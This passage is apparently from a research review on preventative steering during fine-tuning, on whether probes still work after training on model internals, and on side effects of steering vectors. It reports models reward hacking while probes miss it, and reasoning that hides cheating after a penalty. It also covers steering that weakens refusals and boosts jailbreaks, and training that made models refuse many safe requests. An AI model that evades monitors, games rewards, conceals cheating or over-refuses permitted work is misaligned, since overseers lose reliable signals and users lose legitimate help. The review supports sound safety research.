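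Subtracting a fixed vector differs from ablation, although both might be called removing a trait. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Random vectors of the same length left the rate at or below its usual level, and the pattern held across three training runs at each size. The toy model of compensation predicts this increase for a negative steering strength. Steering towards the direction during training did not make models misaligned.

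Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction helps when the misaligned persona is a shortcut for a covert task such as insecure code, but can backfire when the training answers are openly harmful. Their evidence that it can backfire comes from subtraction. Nadaf used projection on a model trained on openly bad advice and prevented misalignment completely, so the choice between subtraction and projection may matter more than the type of training data.

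The training method also affects how much misalignment there is to block. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned 32B model on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA training but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. An ablation result from LoRA training may therefore be weak evidence about full fine-tuning on the same data.

### When the data teach the concept itself

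Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing its activations as it read identical answers after two system prompts. One prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since only the prompts differed, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Projecting out these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

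The projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour in the training data, reducing its score from 0.902 to 0.000, whereas kh4dien and colleagues' models continued to write insecure code. When Kaczér and colleagues added the evil vector, their models still learned to write insecure code but gave much less harmful advice. Giving reckless advice on one subject is probably part of the same disposition as giving it on every subject, so a method that blocks the disposition can't easily preserve the behaviour on one subject.

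Nadaf's score for the narrow behaviour comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made answers more aligned in general would lower this score too. The random directions are also an imperfect control, because they may account for much less of each activation than the persona directions do. Misalignment still fell to 0.0% when Nadaf first removed the persona directions' overlap with a known assistant direction (average cosine 0.565). This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the projection reduces misalignment by damaging the model's usual role as an assistant.

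Blocking a concept during fine-tuning worked better than blocking it at inference time. When Nadaf applied the projection to an already misaligned model while it answered, it removed only 36% of the misalignment. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found an even larger gap in small models that had learned to write vulnerable code from examples labelled "DO NOT USE". Setting four latents to zero at inference time left vulnerable code in 88% of outputs, whereas fine-tuning with the identified latents set to zero reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar gives no comparison with random latents for the second result, so the additional fine-tuning may have caused some of the drop.

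### Watching a concept move in Waterbirds

None of these experiments tracked a blocked concept to see whether training had re-encoded it. Fel and colleagues did, using Waterbirds, a standard test of whether an image classifier can tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their version, all 2,066 training images showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicted the answer as well as the bird did. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which was 51.6% after ordinary training.

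They found the background direction by showing the image model DINOv2 the same 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the difference in activations. Instead of deleting this direction, they added a penalty to the loss whenever the classifier's output depended on it. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to

(∇*s*(*z*)·*v*)²,

where *s* is the output, *z* the activation and *v* the background direction. The penalty is zero if a small change in the activation along *v* leaves the output unchanged.

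The researchers then trained the whole network while keeping the penalty on the original background direction, and repeatedly measured the direction that encoded the background. It barely moved without a penalty. With one, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background direction moved steadily away from the original. The output had stopped depending on the old direction while the network encoded the background along a new one. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen the improvement but not the change in how the network encoded the background.

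The researchers addressed this by recomputing the direction from the same paired images during training and applying the penalty to the new direction. When they did this every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. With longer intervals, the network could encode the background again before the next update. Each update also removes information the network was using, which raises the task loss and renews the pressure to re-encode. The right interval therefore depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would still help with the task.

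The effect of refreshing the direction depended on the penalty. With the simple penalty above, the background remained readable in the activations, but the output stopped using it. A variant multiplied the output's sensitivity by the activation's component along *v*, so training could also reduce the penalty by shrinking that component. With this variant, the network almost entirely stopped encoding the background.

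Methods that erase a concept from the activations, including projection, had a less visible failure at an intermediate layer. One of them, LEACE, makes the average activation the same for land and water backgrounds. Afterwards, a newly fitted linear probe could barely detect the background, scoring 0.59 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. The activations still varied around their shared average in different ways for the two backgrounds, and the next layers could turn that difference back into a linear signal.

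The choice of direction also affected accuracy. With a frozen encoder, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalised direction was the difference between average activations, and about 80% when it was the direction of a trained linear probe. Probe training favours directions with little noise because they make detection easier, but the activations may change more along other directions when the background changes. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be a poor choice for blocking it.

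These findings apply to language models only in part. Waterbirds has a sharply defined concept with two values, and paired images made it easy to follow. Malice is more diffuse, and no one can add it to a text or remove it without changing other things too. Fel and colleagues also trained every weight in the image network, whereas most of the language experiments used adapters, which restrict how the encoding can change. In their own experiment on sycophancy in a language model, a new component appeared early in training but then stopped growing and remained smaller than the original. Re-encoding therefore seems possible in language models, but we can't infer from the image results how fast or complete it would be.

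### Filtering weight updates

Instead of changing activations, developers can filter the updates to the weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this is gentler, because the model can go on using a concept as it did before training and only new reliance on it is blocked. Their method, GRASP, begins with an ordinary LoRA run. For each matrix that the run changed, they find the largest component of the change, which has the form *uv*ᵀ: it responds to the input pattern *v* by writing *u* to the output. They then discard the trained adapter, start again, and remove this component from every gradient *g* for that matrix:

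*g* ← *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ.

⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ measures the gradient's component along *uv*ᵀ. The method needs no labels for the unwanted trait, but assumes that the trait accounts for the largest component. The argument is that a persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a complex task such as writing insecure code spreads its changes over many smaller skills. If the task were simple, it might account for the largest component instead.

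To test the value of not using labels, the researchers also filtered gradients using a direction they extracted from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned. The table gives results for the 32B coding model. The misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers.

| Defence | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
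| Labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction, most of the protection disappeared during the second pass. Misalignment, measured with incoherent answers included, rose from 1.0% to 9.8%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to re-encoding, which would make it the nearest language-model counterpart to Waterbirds. But the model also learned much more of the coding task in the second pass, so the low rate after the first may partly reflect too little training. Comparing the activations after each pass would help distinguish these explanations. Longer training alone doesn't explain the relapse, since GRASP's protection lasted for three passes.

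GRASP's advantage was less clear on bad medical advice. In a 1.5B model, it reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% and left the narrow behaviour unchanged, at 2.28 out of 5. Ablating activations during training reduced misalignment only to 1.3%, but the narrow behaviour scored higher, at 2.85. In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned politically right. The model's average right-leaning score on unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 without a defence and to 0.397 with GRASP.

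Nadaf filtered weight gradients so that the matrices that write to the residual stream could not learn to write along the persona directions. This barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. A likely reason is that Nadaf took the directions from activations, and they barely overlapped with the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. GRASP takes its directions from those weight changes. Each matrix's original weights can also still write along a blocked direction, and training can change the inputs they receive from earlier layers.

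Nadaf also tried directions taken from the weight changes of misaligned models. Preventing training from writing along these directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than blocking random directions did, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. Taking directions from weight changes therefore isn't enough to reproduce GRASP's results.

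### Confining the trait to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the trait, but in weights that the developer later deletes. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends updates from examples labelled as bad to a separate part of the network. Once that part produces the trait, it also lowers the loss on unlabelled bad examples, so training on them pushes the remaining weights less strongly towards the trait. The method works even when many labels are missing, but it still needs some bad examples to be labelled.

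An independent researcher tried to replace the labels with a steering vector. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and programming problems in which the model could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its solutions. The vector was the average difference in activations between about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions. In the first experiment, the model cheated on 32.3% of held-out problems without routing and on none with it. However, a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves also reduced cheating to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 9.4%.

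The problem arose because, to save time, the researcher had added four ready-made cheating solutions to each batch for the first 30 steps, but no ready-made honest ones. The vectors only had to distinguish the added text from the model's own writing, and almost any meaningful direction could do that.

When the model wrote all the solutions itself, the vectors were poor at detecting cheating. The researcher scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that were cheating) with recall (the share of cheating solutions that were flagged), giving more weight to precision. False alarms matter because they send honest learning to the weights that the developer will delete. The best vector extracted without labels from the training run scored 0.45, and the vampire vector scored up to 0.37. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69,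 so better example pairs alone would probably not have made the method precise enough.

The researcher then used the vector only to set the starting weights of an adapter, with one half pointing towards cheating and the other away from it. After training, the model cheated on 52.9% of problems, and deleting the first half reduced this to 19.5%. With the signs reversed, the model cheated on 22% after the deletion. With only 32 held-out problems, the difference between 19.5% and 22% could easily be noise, and much of the reduction may have come from deleting half of the adapter, regardless of the vector's direction.

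## Whether a model can still be monitored after training on its internals

A developer who steers against a trait during training may also want to probe the finished model for it. Safety researchers disagree about whether that probe would still be informative. Most of the dispute and most of the evidence concern training on probe scores. Steering is related to that practice, but the arguments apply to it only partly.

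### The argument for keeping internals out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that optimising a system against a detector of bad thoughts selects both for better thoughts and for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the practice "the most forbidden technique" and urged developers to train only on what a model outputs.

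Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 of every 1,000 answers, and a probe catches 90 of them. If training against the probe eliminates those 90, the model still deceives users in 10 of every 1,000 answers, and the probe misses all 10. If training instead changes how the model represents the 90 so that the probe misses them, the model still deceives users in 100 of every 1,000. The probe detects nothing in either outcome, so the developer can't tell from its readings which one has happened.

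Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, as a final test before release. A reader who commented on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argued that this test should stay separate from training. Developers who train on behaviour can check the model's written reasoning for signs that they have only hidden the problem. If they train on the reasoning too, they can still check activations. Once they also train on activations, they have nothing left to check. The reader expects companies to assume that a useful method leaves monitoring intact unless someone has already shown otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

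### Replies and a rejoinder

Adding a fixed vector during training avoids part of this problem. The loss doesn't include a detector's score, so making a concept harder to read wouldn't lower the loss.

Compensation can still disturb a probe as a side effect. Suppose a probe points in the same direction as the steering vector, harmful texts score 3, harmless ones score 0, and the monitor raises an alarm above 1.5. If the vector added 2 to every score during training and the weights compensated fully, removing it leaves scores of 1 and −2, and the monitor misses every harmful text. The developer could restore the monitor by lowering the threshold, because the gap between the scores is still 3. If the probe had the same length but a cosine of 0.5 with the vector, each score would fall by only 1, and harmful texts would still trigger the alarm.

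Real compensation is uneven, so the gap could also shrink. Grant and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They found that a steered model's activations lay lower along the evil direction than the original model's, even though the steered model gave more evil answers. They measured this only on evil texts, so we can't tell whether a probe could still have separated evil texts from harmless ones.

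Nanda counts steering and ablation as uses of internals in training, along with adding probe scores to the loss or the reward, and he doesn't expect them all to be equally damaging. One reason is his easiest-path argument. Another is that a frozen probe is less risky than one that developers keep retraining. If training makes a frozen probe stop working, developers can probably fit a new one afterwards. But if they refit the probe every 100 steps, each new probe detects the concept in its new encoding, and training then pushes against that encoding too. Nanda fears that this would eventually produce models whose concepts no such probe can read. He also expects retraining to make the method work better, so developers would be tempted to do it despite the greater danger.

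Another reader doubted that refitting changes the risk. If a model has already moved a concept to a new linear direction, its next move will probably be linear too, so each refit repeats the original risk. Nanda replied that repeated refitting creates much more pressure to make the concept unreadable. He also questions how much monitoring ability there is to lose. In February 2026 he wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector and that nobody had settled whether interpretability is useful as a final test. He sees interpretability as a range of techniques, some of which could work when others fail. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones might still work, as might models that answer questions about activations in words.

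One researcher argues from the human brain that a system can be rewarded according to its internal beliefs without the reward directly changing those beliefs. People feel compassion when they believe a distant friend is suffering, which suggests that the brain computes some of its rewards from its own beliefs, yet people don't generally lose the ability to recognise suffering. On this account, rewards change what a person wants, while a separate process of prediction changes what the person believes. The researcher acknowledges that if a system happens upon a form of deception that goes undetected, the reward will still reinforce it. Language models also lack this division between beliefs and desires, since the same weights serve both. The nearest equivalent is probably to compute the probe's score on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training can't change.

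Goodfire defends a more ambitious programme, which would split the gradient from each training example into parts with recognisable meanings and let developers choose which parts the weights should learn. It compares ordinary training to a control system with no feedback, because developers choose the data, train, and discover only afterwards what the model has learned. In its example, a model trains on mathematics answers written in pirate language, and the gradient contains parts for arithmetic, pirate speech, an encouraging tone and sentences that begin with "So". A developer might keep only the arithmetic. Goodfire accepts that projecting out the pirate part fails, but says it has found other ways of changing the gradient that training has not yet bypassed. It suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the test remains independent.

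A critic of the company replied that choosing among the parts helps only if developers know all of them and interpret them correctly, and that otherwise selection moves into whatever they don't understand. The objection has some force, because Grant and colleagues found that most of the change steering makes to the gradient is in unlabelled directions. But this doesn't establish how much of an unwanted trait those directions can carry, or whether a new probe would find it there.

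### Training on a probe's score

Fel and colleagues measured how several kinds of training affect probes. Most of their language-model experiments put a probe's score into the loss or the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about steering.

A score can affect training in two ways. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and *s*(*y*) the probe's score on that answer. The gradient of the average score is

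∇E[*s*] = E[*s*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)] + E[∇*s*(*y*)].

The ∇log π term makes high-scoring answers less likely, while the ∇*s* term changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. Researchers can drop the ∇*s* term by treating the score as a fixed number, as reinforcement learning normally does with rewards. If a frozen copy of the model computes the score, ∇*s* is already zero. A fixed steering vector contributes neither term, and can affect a probe only through the changes that training makes in response to the vector.

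The researchers distinguish several meanings of "monitorable" by testing the original probe unchanged, a new linear probe at the same layer, a nonlinear probe at that layer, a probe at another layer, and a separate model that reads the text. A concept that the original probe misses may still be easy to find with a new one.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives a range that contains the target and forbids the model to open a file that gives the exact number. The model can improve honestly by noticing that the target is always the lowest number in the range. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time within ten updates, and it stopped solving puzzles honestly.

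The researchers then subtracted a score for forbidden file access from the reward. To calculate it, they compared the highest reading at layer 19 during each attempt with those from other attempts at the same puzzle. Every version of this penalty nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions eventually reached 96% to 98%. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. The improvement also carried over to chess puzzles that the models had never trained on. When a forbidden file contained the best move, the original model looked at it in 30% of games and the penalised models in at most 0.4%.

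The versions that stopped the cheating equally well had very different effects on the original probe. The table shows these results and those from a second experiment, on harmful requests.

| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe after training, with ∇*s* | Original probe after training, without ∇*s* | New linear probe after training with ∇*s* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
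| Countdown (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful requests (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted actions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores above a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

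When gradients passed through the score, the original Countdown probe became almost useless, even though the model had stopped cheating. When they didn't, the probe remained useful, but its error rate still rose from 2% to between 10% and 13%. If a model takes 1,000 actions, ten of them forbidden, and the probe has the same error rate on allowed and forbidden actions, a 2% error rate produces about 20 false alarms and a 12% error rate produces about 120. The false alarms might make the original probe impractical well before it stopped working.

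### Frozen probes, refitted probes and harmful answers

The experiment on harmful requests follows Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, who used probes as the only signal for improving a model. They began with two models that readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the refusals. For each token the models wrote, the loss was

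max(0, 1 + *z*),

where *z* is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful. The loss reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term kept the models' answers to ordinary requests close to the originals.

When the researchers froze the probe, the loss fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers, with an average harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz predict this failure. When the researchers kept updating the probe, harmful answers became much less common. The same procedure with dishonesty probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

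Retraining made the method more effective, as Nanda expected, without the loss of readability he feared. New linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 (0.88 and 0.89 in the original models) and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 (0.99 in the original models).

The harmlessness training had odd effects on the answers, because a probe's score doesn't specify what a good answer is. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' responses. When a user asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model explained that a "bomb" dish is an exceptionally tasty one and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The honesty training caused no such damage.

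Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness training and tested both the original probe and new ones. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the training probe along the way. This is compatible with Libon and colleagues' results. The concept remained easy to find, but the monitor from before training no longer detected it reliably.

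To check that the gradient through the score was responsible, Fel and colleagues added the probe loss to a method that had left the probe mostly intact. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. In these runs, reinforcement learning without gradients through the probe did less harm to the original probe than training with them, and new probes worked about equally well after either kind of training. One commenter on Nanda's essay had expected reinforcement learning without these gradients to be worse, because the model would learn to avoid probes in general instead of one in particular.

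Goodfire's proposal to train with some tools and test with others worked less well in its simplest form, which is to test at a different layer. The probe loss was applied at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because gradients pass back through all the earlier layers and changes there affect everything after them. Testing at a different layer is therefore not an independent check, at least with a probe from before training.

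After 400 updates, the original probe in Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87, and nonlinear ones added only 0.02 to 0.04. Here too, linear probes could detect the concept, even after a longer run with frequent refitting.

Researchers trained a small artificial network while projecting out an unwanted feature, and recomputed the projection at different intervals. When they recomputed it every 20 steps or less often, a new linear probe explained at least 90% of the variation in the feature. When they recomputed it every ten steps or more often, a new linear probe explained at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe explained 99% and the network still used the feature. This is a single run of a toy model, but it supports Nanda's worry. Repeated projection is also closer to concept ablation than a probe loss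 is.

In the main runs, rewards computed by a frozen copy of the model gave the best combination of behaviour and monitoring. They lowered average harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01 and left the original probe's AUROC at 0.84 or 0.85. However, the trained models refused more harmless requests, between 14% and 20% of them on one test. Goodfire reports a similar result for hallucinations. In its work, a probe on a frozen copy supplied the rewards through billions of tokens of training and could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

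But when Fel and colleagues continued the harmlessness training for 400 updates in Mistral and 1,000 in Llama, the answers to harmful requests turned into long moralising speeches or strings of refusals, which the reward favoured. Mistral answered only 40% of safe requests, and Llama 58%. The original probe still worked, with an AUROC of about 0.85. As the rejoinder to Goodfire predicts, training had changed something that the reward didn't measure, but the change was visible in the text. Most of these harmlessness results come from one training run per setting.

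### What a surviving probe can show

Fel and colleagues found that a concept's direction can move far during training without breaking the monitor. Steering research often tracks this movement on the assumption that a large shift means the monitor no longer works. With rewards from a frozen copy, the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers turned by about 50° in Mistral, yet the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. Training through the probe turned the direction by up to 62° and ruined the monitor. Checking whether a probe still works therefore requires testing it on labelled examples.

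In the Waterbirds experiments, whether the original probe still worked depended more on the method than on the amount of protection. When the researchers intervened at an intermediate layer of the image model, penalties on how the output used the background left the probe with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1. Projection reduced it to chance because it removes the information the probe uses. Concept ablation does the same while it is active. A monitor placed at that point would be useless during training. Once the developer switched the projection off, the monitor's usefulness would depend on how the model had encoded the concept during training.

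Fel and colleagues report the closest result for sycophancy. They trained OLMo 3 on preferences while penalising reliance on the sycophancy direction. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe separated the test cases perfectly throughout. This was a single run, and it used the penalty rather than preventative steering. The test was also fairly easy because it contrasted replies such as "I stand corrected" with replies in which the assistant disagreed. A probe could do well by recognising those phrases without detecting a general tendency to give in.

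All these tests rely on known examples. On Countdown, the researchers ran the original model's attempts through the trained model and read the resulting activations. This shows whether the trained model still represents cheating when it processes examples of it. A monitor in use has to detect the trained model's own cheating, which may take a form that the old examples don't contain. This difference may be small for harmful instructions, since people can recognise them in the text, but it could be large for deception, because a developer might have no confirmed examples from the trained model to fit or test a new probe on.

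The strongest form of the objection therefore remains partly untested. It concerns capable models with unwanted tendencies that nobody has identified, but researchers have only tested behaviour they chose in advance, in models with at most 32 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

### When a reward is enough to move the activations

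In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that keeping gradients away from the probe doesn't always protect a monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming, medical conversation and biography writing, three tasks in which the model can earn rewards dishonestly, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

On the programming task, the researchers lowered the reward whenever a probe flagged an answer, without passing gradients through the probe. Most runs still ended in cheating. At first the models learned to cheat in ways the probe already tended to miss. After cheating had become common, their activations also shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have with the original model's activations.

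The contrast with Countdown may have several causes. Wong and colleagues used a smaller model, longer training and a nonlinear probe fitted to data from other tasks. Their penalty also left much of the cheating in place, whereas Fel and colleagues' models stopped cheating almost at once, leaving little to conceal. But the remaining cheating can't fully explain the contrast. When Wong and colleagues used a probe fitted to cheating from earlier runs of the same task, it did suppress cheating in new runs, but the activations still shifted. The probe's scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores remained stable only when the researchers repeated the runs that had supplied the probe's data.

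A probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Training can exploit a real probe's mistakes because they recur on the same kinds of answer, whereas random errors have no pattern to exploit. Steering with a fixed vector doesn't reward those recurring mistakes, which is still the best reason to expect it to damage monitors less. But a developer who tries many vectors and keeps the model with the lowest probe score does reward them, even if no training run uses the score.

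### An accident with written reasoning

In February 2026, Nanda thought companies were unlikely to use internals in training their largest models soon, because it would mean changing highly optimised software. A commenter disagreed and estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days. Written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, is much easier to include in training, and developers can include it by accident.

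Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe such a case at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

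If cheating rose in line with those features, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. Most cheating still left a trace in the reasoning, but anyone judging the model by how often it discussed cheating would have concluded that it was improving. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned the penalty, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty itself therefore probably caused the decline in mentions.

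The incident shows that an ordinary mistake in setting up training can make a monitor less informative. It involved text and a direct penalty, so it doesn't show that steering would have the same effect. Google estimated the effect in the incident by comparing how often the reasoning mentioned cheating with how often the solutions showed signs of it. A developer who steers against a concept and then monitors the same direction needs a comparable check on behaviour.

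## Unintended changes from steering a finished model

Studies of inference-time steering can help developers decide which behaviours to test when checking a trained model for off-target changes, because these studies use the same kinds of vectors as training-time steering and the same concepts overlap. If adding a sycophancy vector to a finished model also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, the vector will probably affect refusal during training too.

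But these studies don't change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing, and training with the vector might reverse a side effect. If a vector weakens refusal while the training examples show the model refusing as often as before, the weights would adjust to compensate, and the model would refuse too much once the developer removed the vector. If the examples don't affect refusal, the weights would not adjust in this way, and refusal would return to normal. Developers can therefore use side effects in a finished model to decide what to test after training, but not to predict the size or direction of a change.

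### Harmless aims and weaker refusals

Companies may want to steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making it more helpful or keeping its output in a fixed format. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tried both on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, pairing each with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They built a second vector by comparing requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON.

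Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON in Llama-2's answers from 61% to 74%. But both vectors also led to more harmful answers on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The compliance vector raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, while cutting its refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

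The compliance result isn't very surprising, since the vector, which was built without any harmful requests, is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON result is harder to explain. Xiong and colleagues think that steering mainly changes how an answer begins. They found that it shifted the model's next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests. Models usually refuse in their opening words, so an answer that starts as a JSON object tends to continue as an ordinary answer. They also found that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests in among the harmless ones on a two-dimensional map of the activations, but such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence.

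Steering also made existing attacks more effective. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama-2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. The later conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

If these vectors weaken refusals because they overlap with the refusal direction, the amount of overlap should predict the size of the effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They gave the models 100 harmful requests, with and without simple attack prompts. Steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points when there was no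 attack prompt, but with one it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector.

They summarised each vector's effect as a slope,

*s* = (*A*(1.5) − *A*(−1.5)) / 3,

where *A*(*m*) is the rate of harmful answers at steering strength *m*. For one type of attack prompt, the vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this slope in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-32B, a difference of 0.1 in the cosine corresponded to a difference of about 19 percentage points per unit of strength. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine explained only 2% of the variation.

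Removing the refusal component from the vectors consistently weakened their effect on safety, which suggests that the overlap contributes to that effect and isn't just correlated with it. The names of the traits didn't reliably predict how their vectors would affect safety. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AIs made models harder to attack. The relationship between overlap and safety was steeper in larger Qwen models, and Li and colleagues conclude that these models are more sensitive to overlap. However, their method doesn't scale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors in the larger models might explain some of the trend.

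### Random directions

Vectors with almost no overlap with the refusal direction can also weaken refusals, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families in random directions while giving them harmful requests. In the main test, they tried each of 100 requests with 1,000 directions. A second model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe.

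The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, from September 2025, reports that random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, a range one of the researchers repeated in a later summary. The abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2026 gives 1% to 13%. The difference appears to come mainly from steering strength. In the first version, the added vector was up to twice as long as the average activation. In the revision, the researchers steered at a middle layer and kept the strength low enough that the models' general abilities barely fell. The 27% also matches the result for a single category of request in a single model, since Llama3-8B complied with 27% of requests about malware and hacking but 17% of requests overall. The lower range is a better guide to ordinary use because a developer would be unlikely to deploy a model that steering had visibly damaged.

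Another finding is also weaker in the revision. In the first version, directions that a sparse autoencoder had linked to harmless concepts raised compliance by 2 to 4 points more than random ones, but the published abstract describes the two as comparable. Of 1,000 sparse autoencoder directions, 353 made the model comply with at least five of the 100 requests, as did 387 of 1,000 random directions. A direction that worked on one request usually failed on others, so developers can't simply list the dangerous directions. The effects of vectors for particular languages were just as hard to predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Russian vector led to 12.4% compliance and an Arabic one to 0.9%.

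Random directions barely overlap with the refusal direction, so the added vector's length may matter more than its direction. Models of this kind rescale each activation before a layer processes it. If a researcher adds a perpendicular vector twice as long as the activation, the original activation's length is 1/√5, or about 45%, of the result's. After rescaling, later layers receive every concept in the original activation, including the harmfulness of a request, at less than half its usual strength. This would also explain why the damage depends so heavily on steering strength.

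The random-steering and overlap explanations are compatible, because the slope Li and colleagues used cancels any effect that doesn't depend on the vector's sign. A vector that raised harmful answers by 10 points when added and by 10 points when subtracted would have a slope of zero. Overlap could therefore explain most of the difference between adding and subtracting a vector, while the size of the disturbance could cause further harm in both directions.

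In training-time steering, a vector perpendicular to refusal therefore isn't necessarily safe at high strengths. Grant and colleagues' random vector barely affected the model's learning of evil, but it may still have affected refusals.

### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to reduce this over-refusal. They compared five ways of building the intervention, each designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests. They checked for side effects on general abilities, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of harmful requests accompanied by an attack prompt. The last test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 attack prompts.

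The table gives results for the simplest method, a difference between average activations. Each cell shows the score before and after steering, from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | Safety on harmful requests | Safety under attack |
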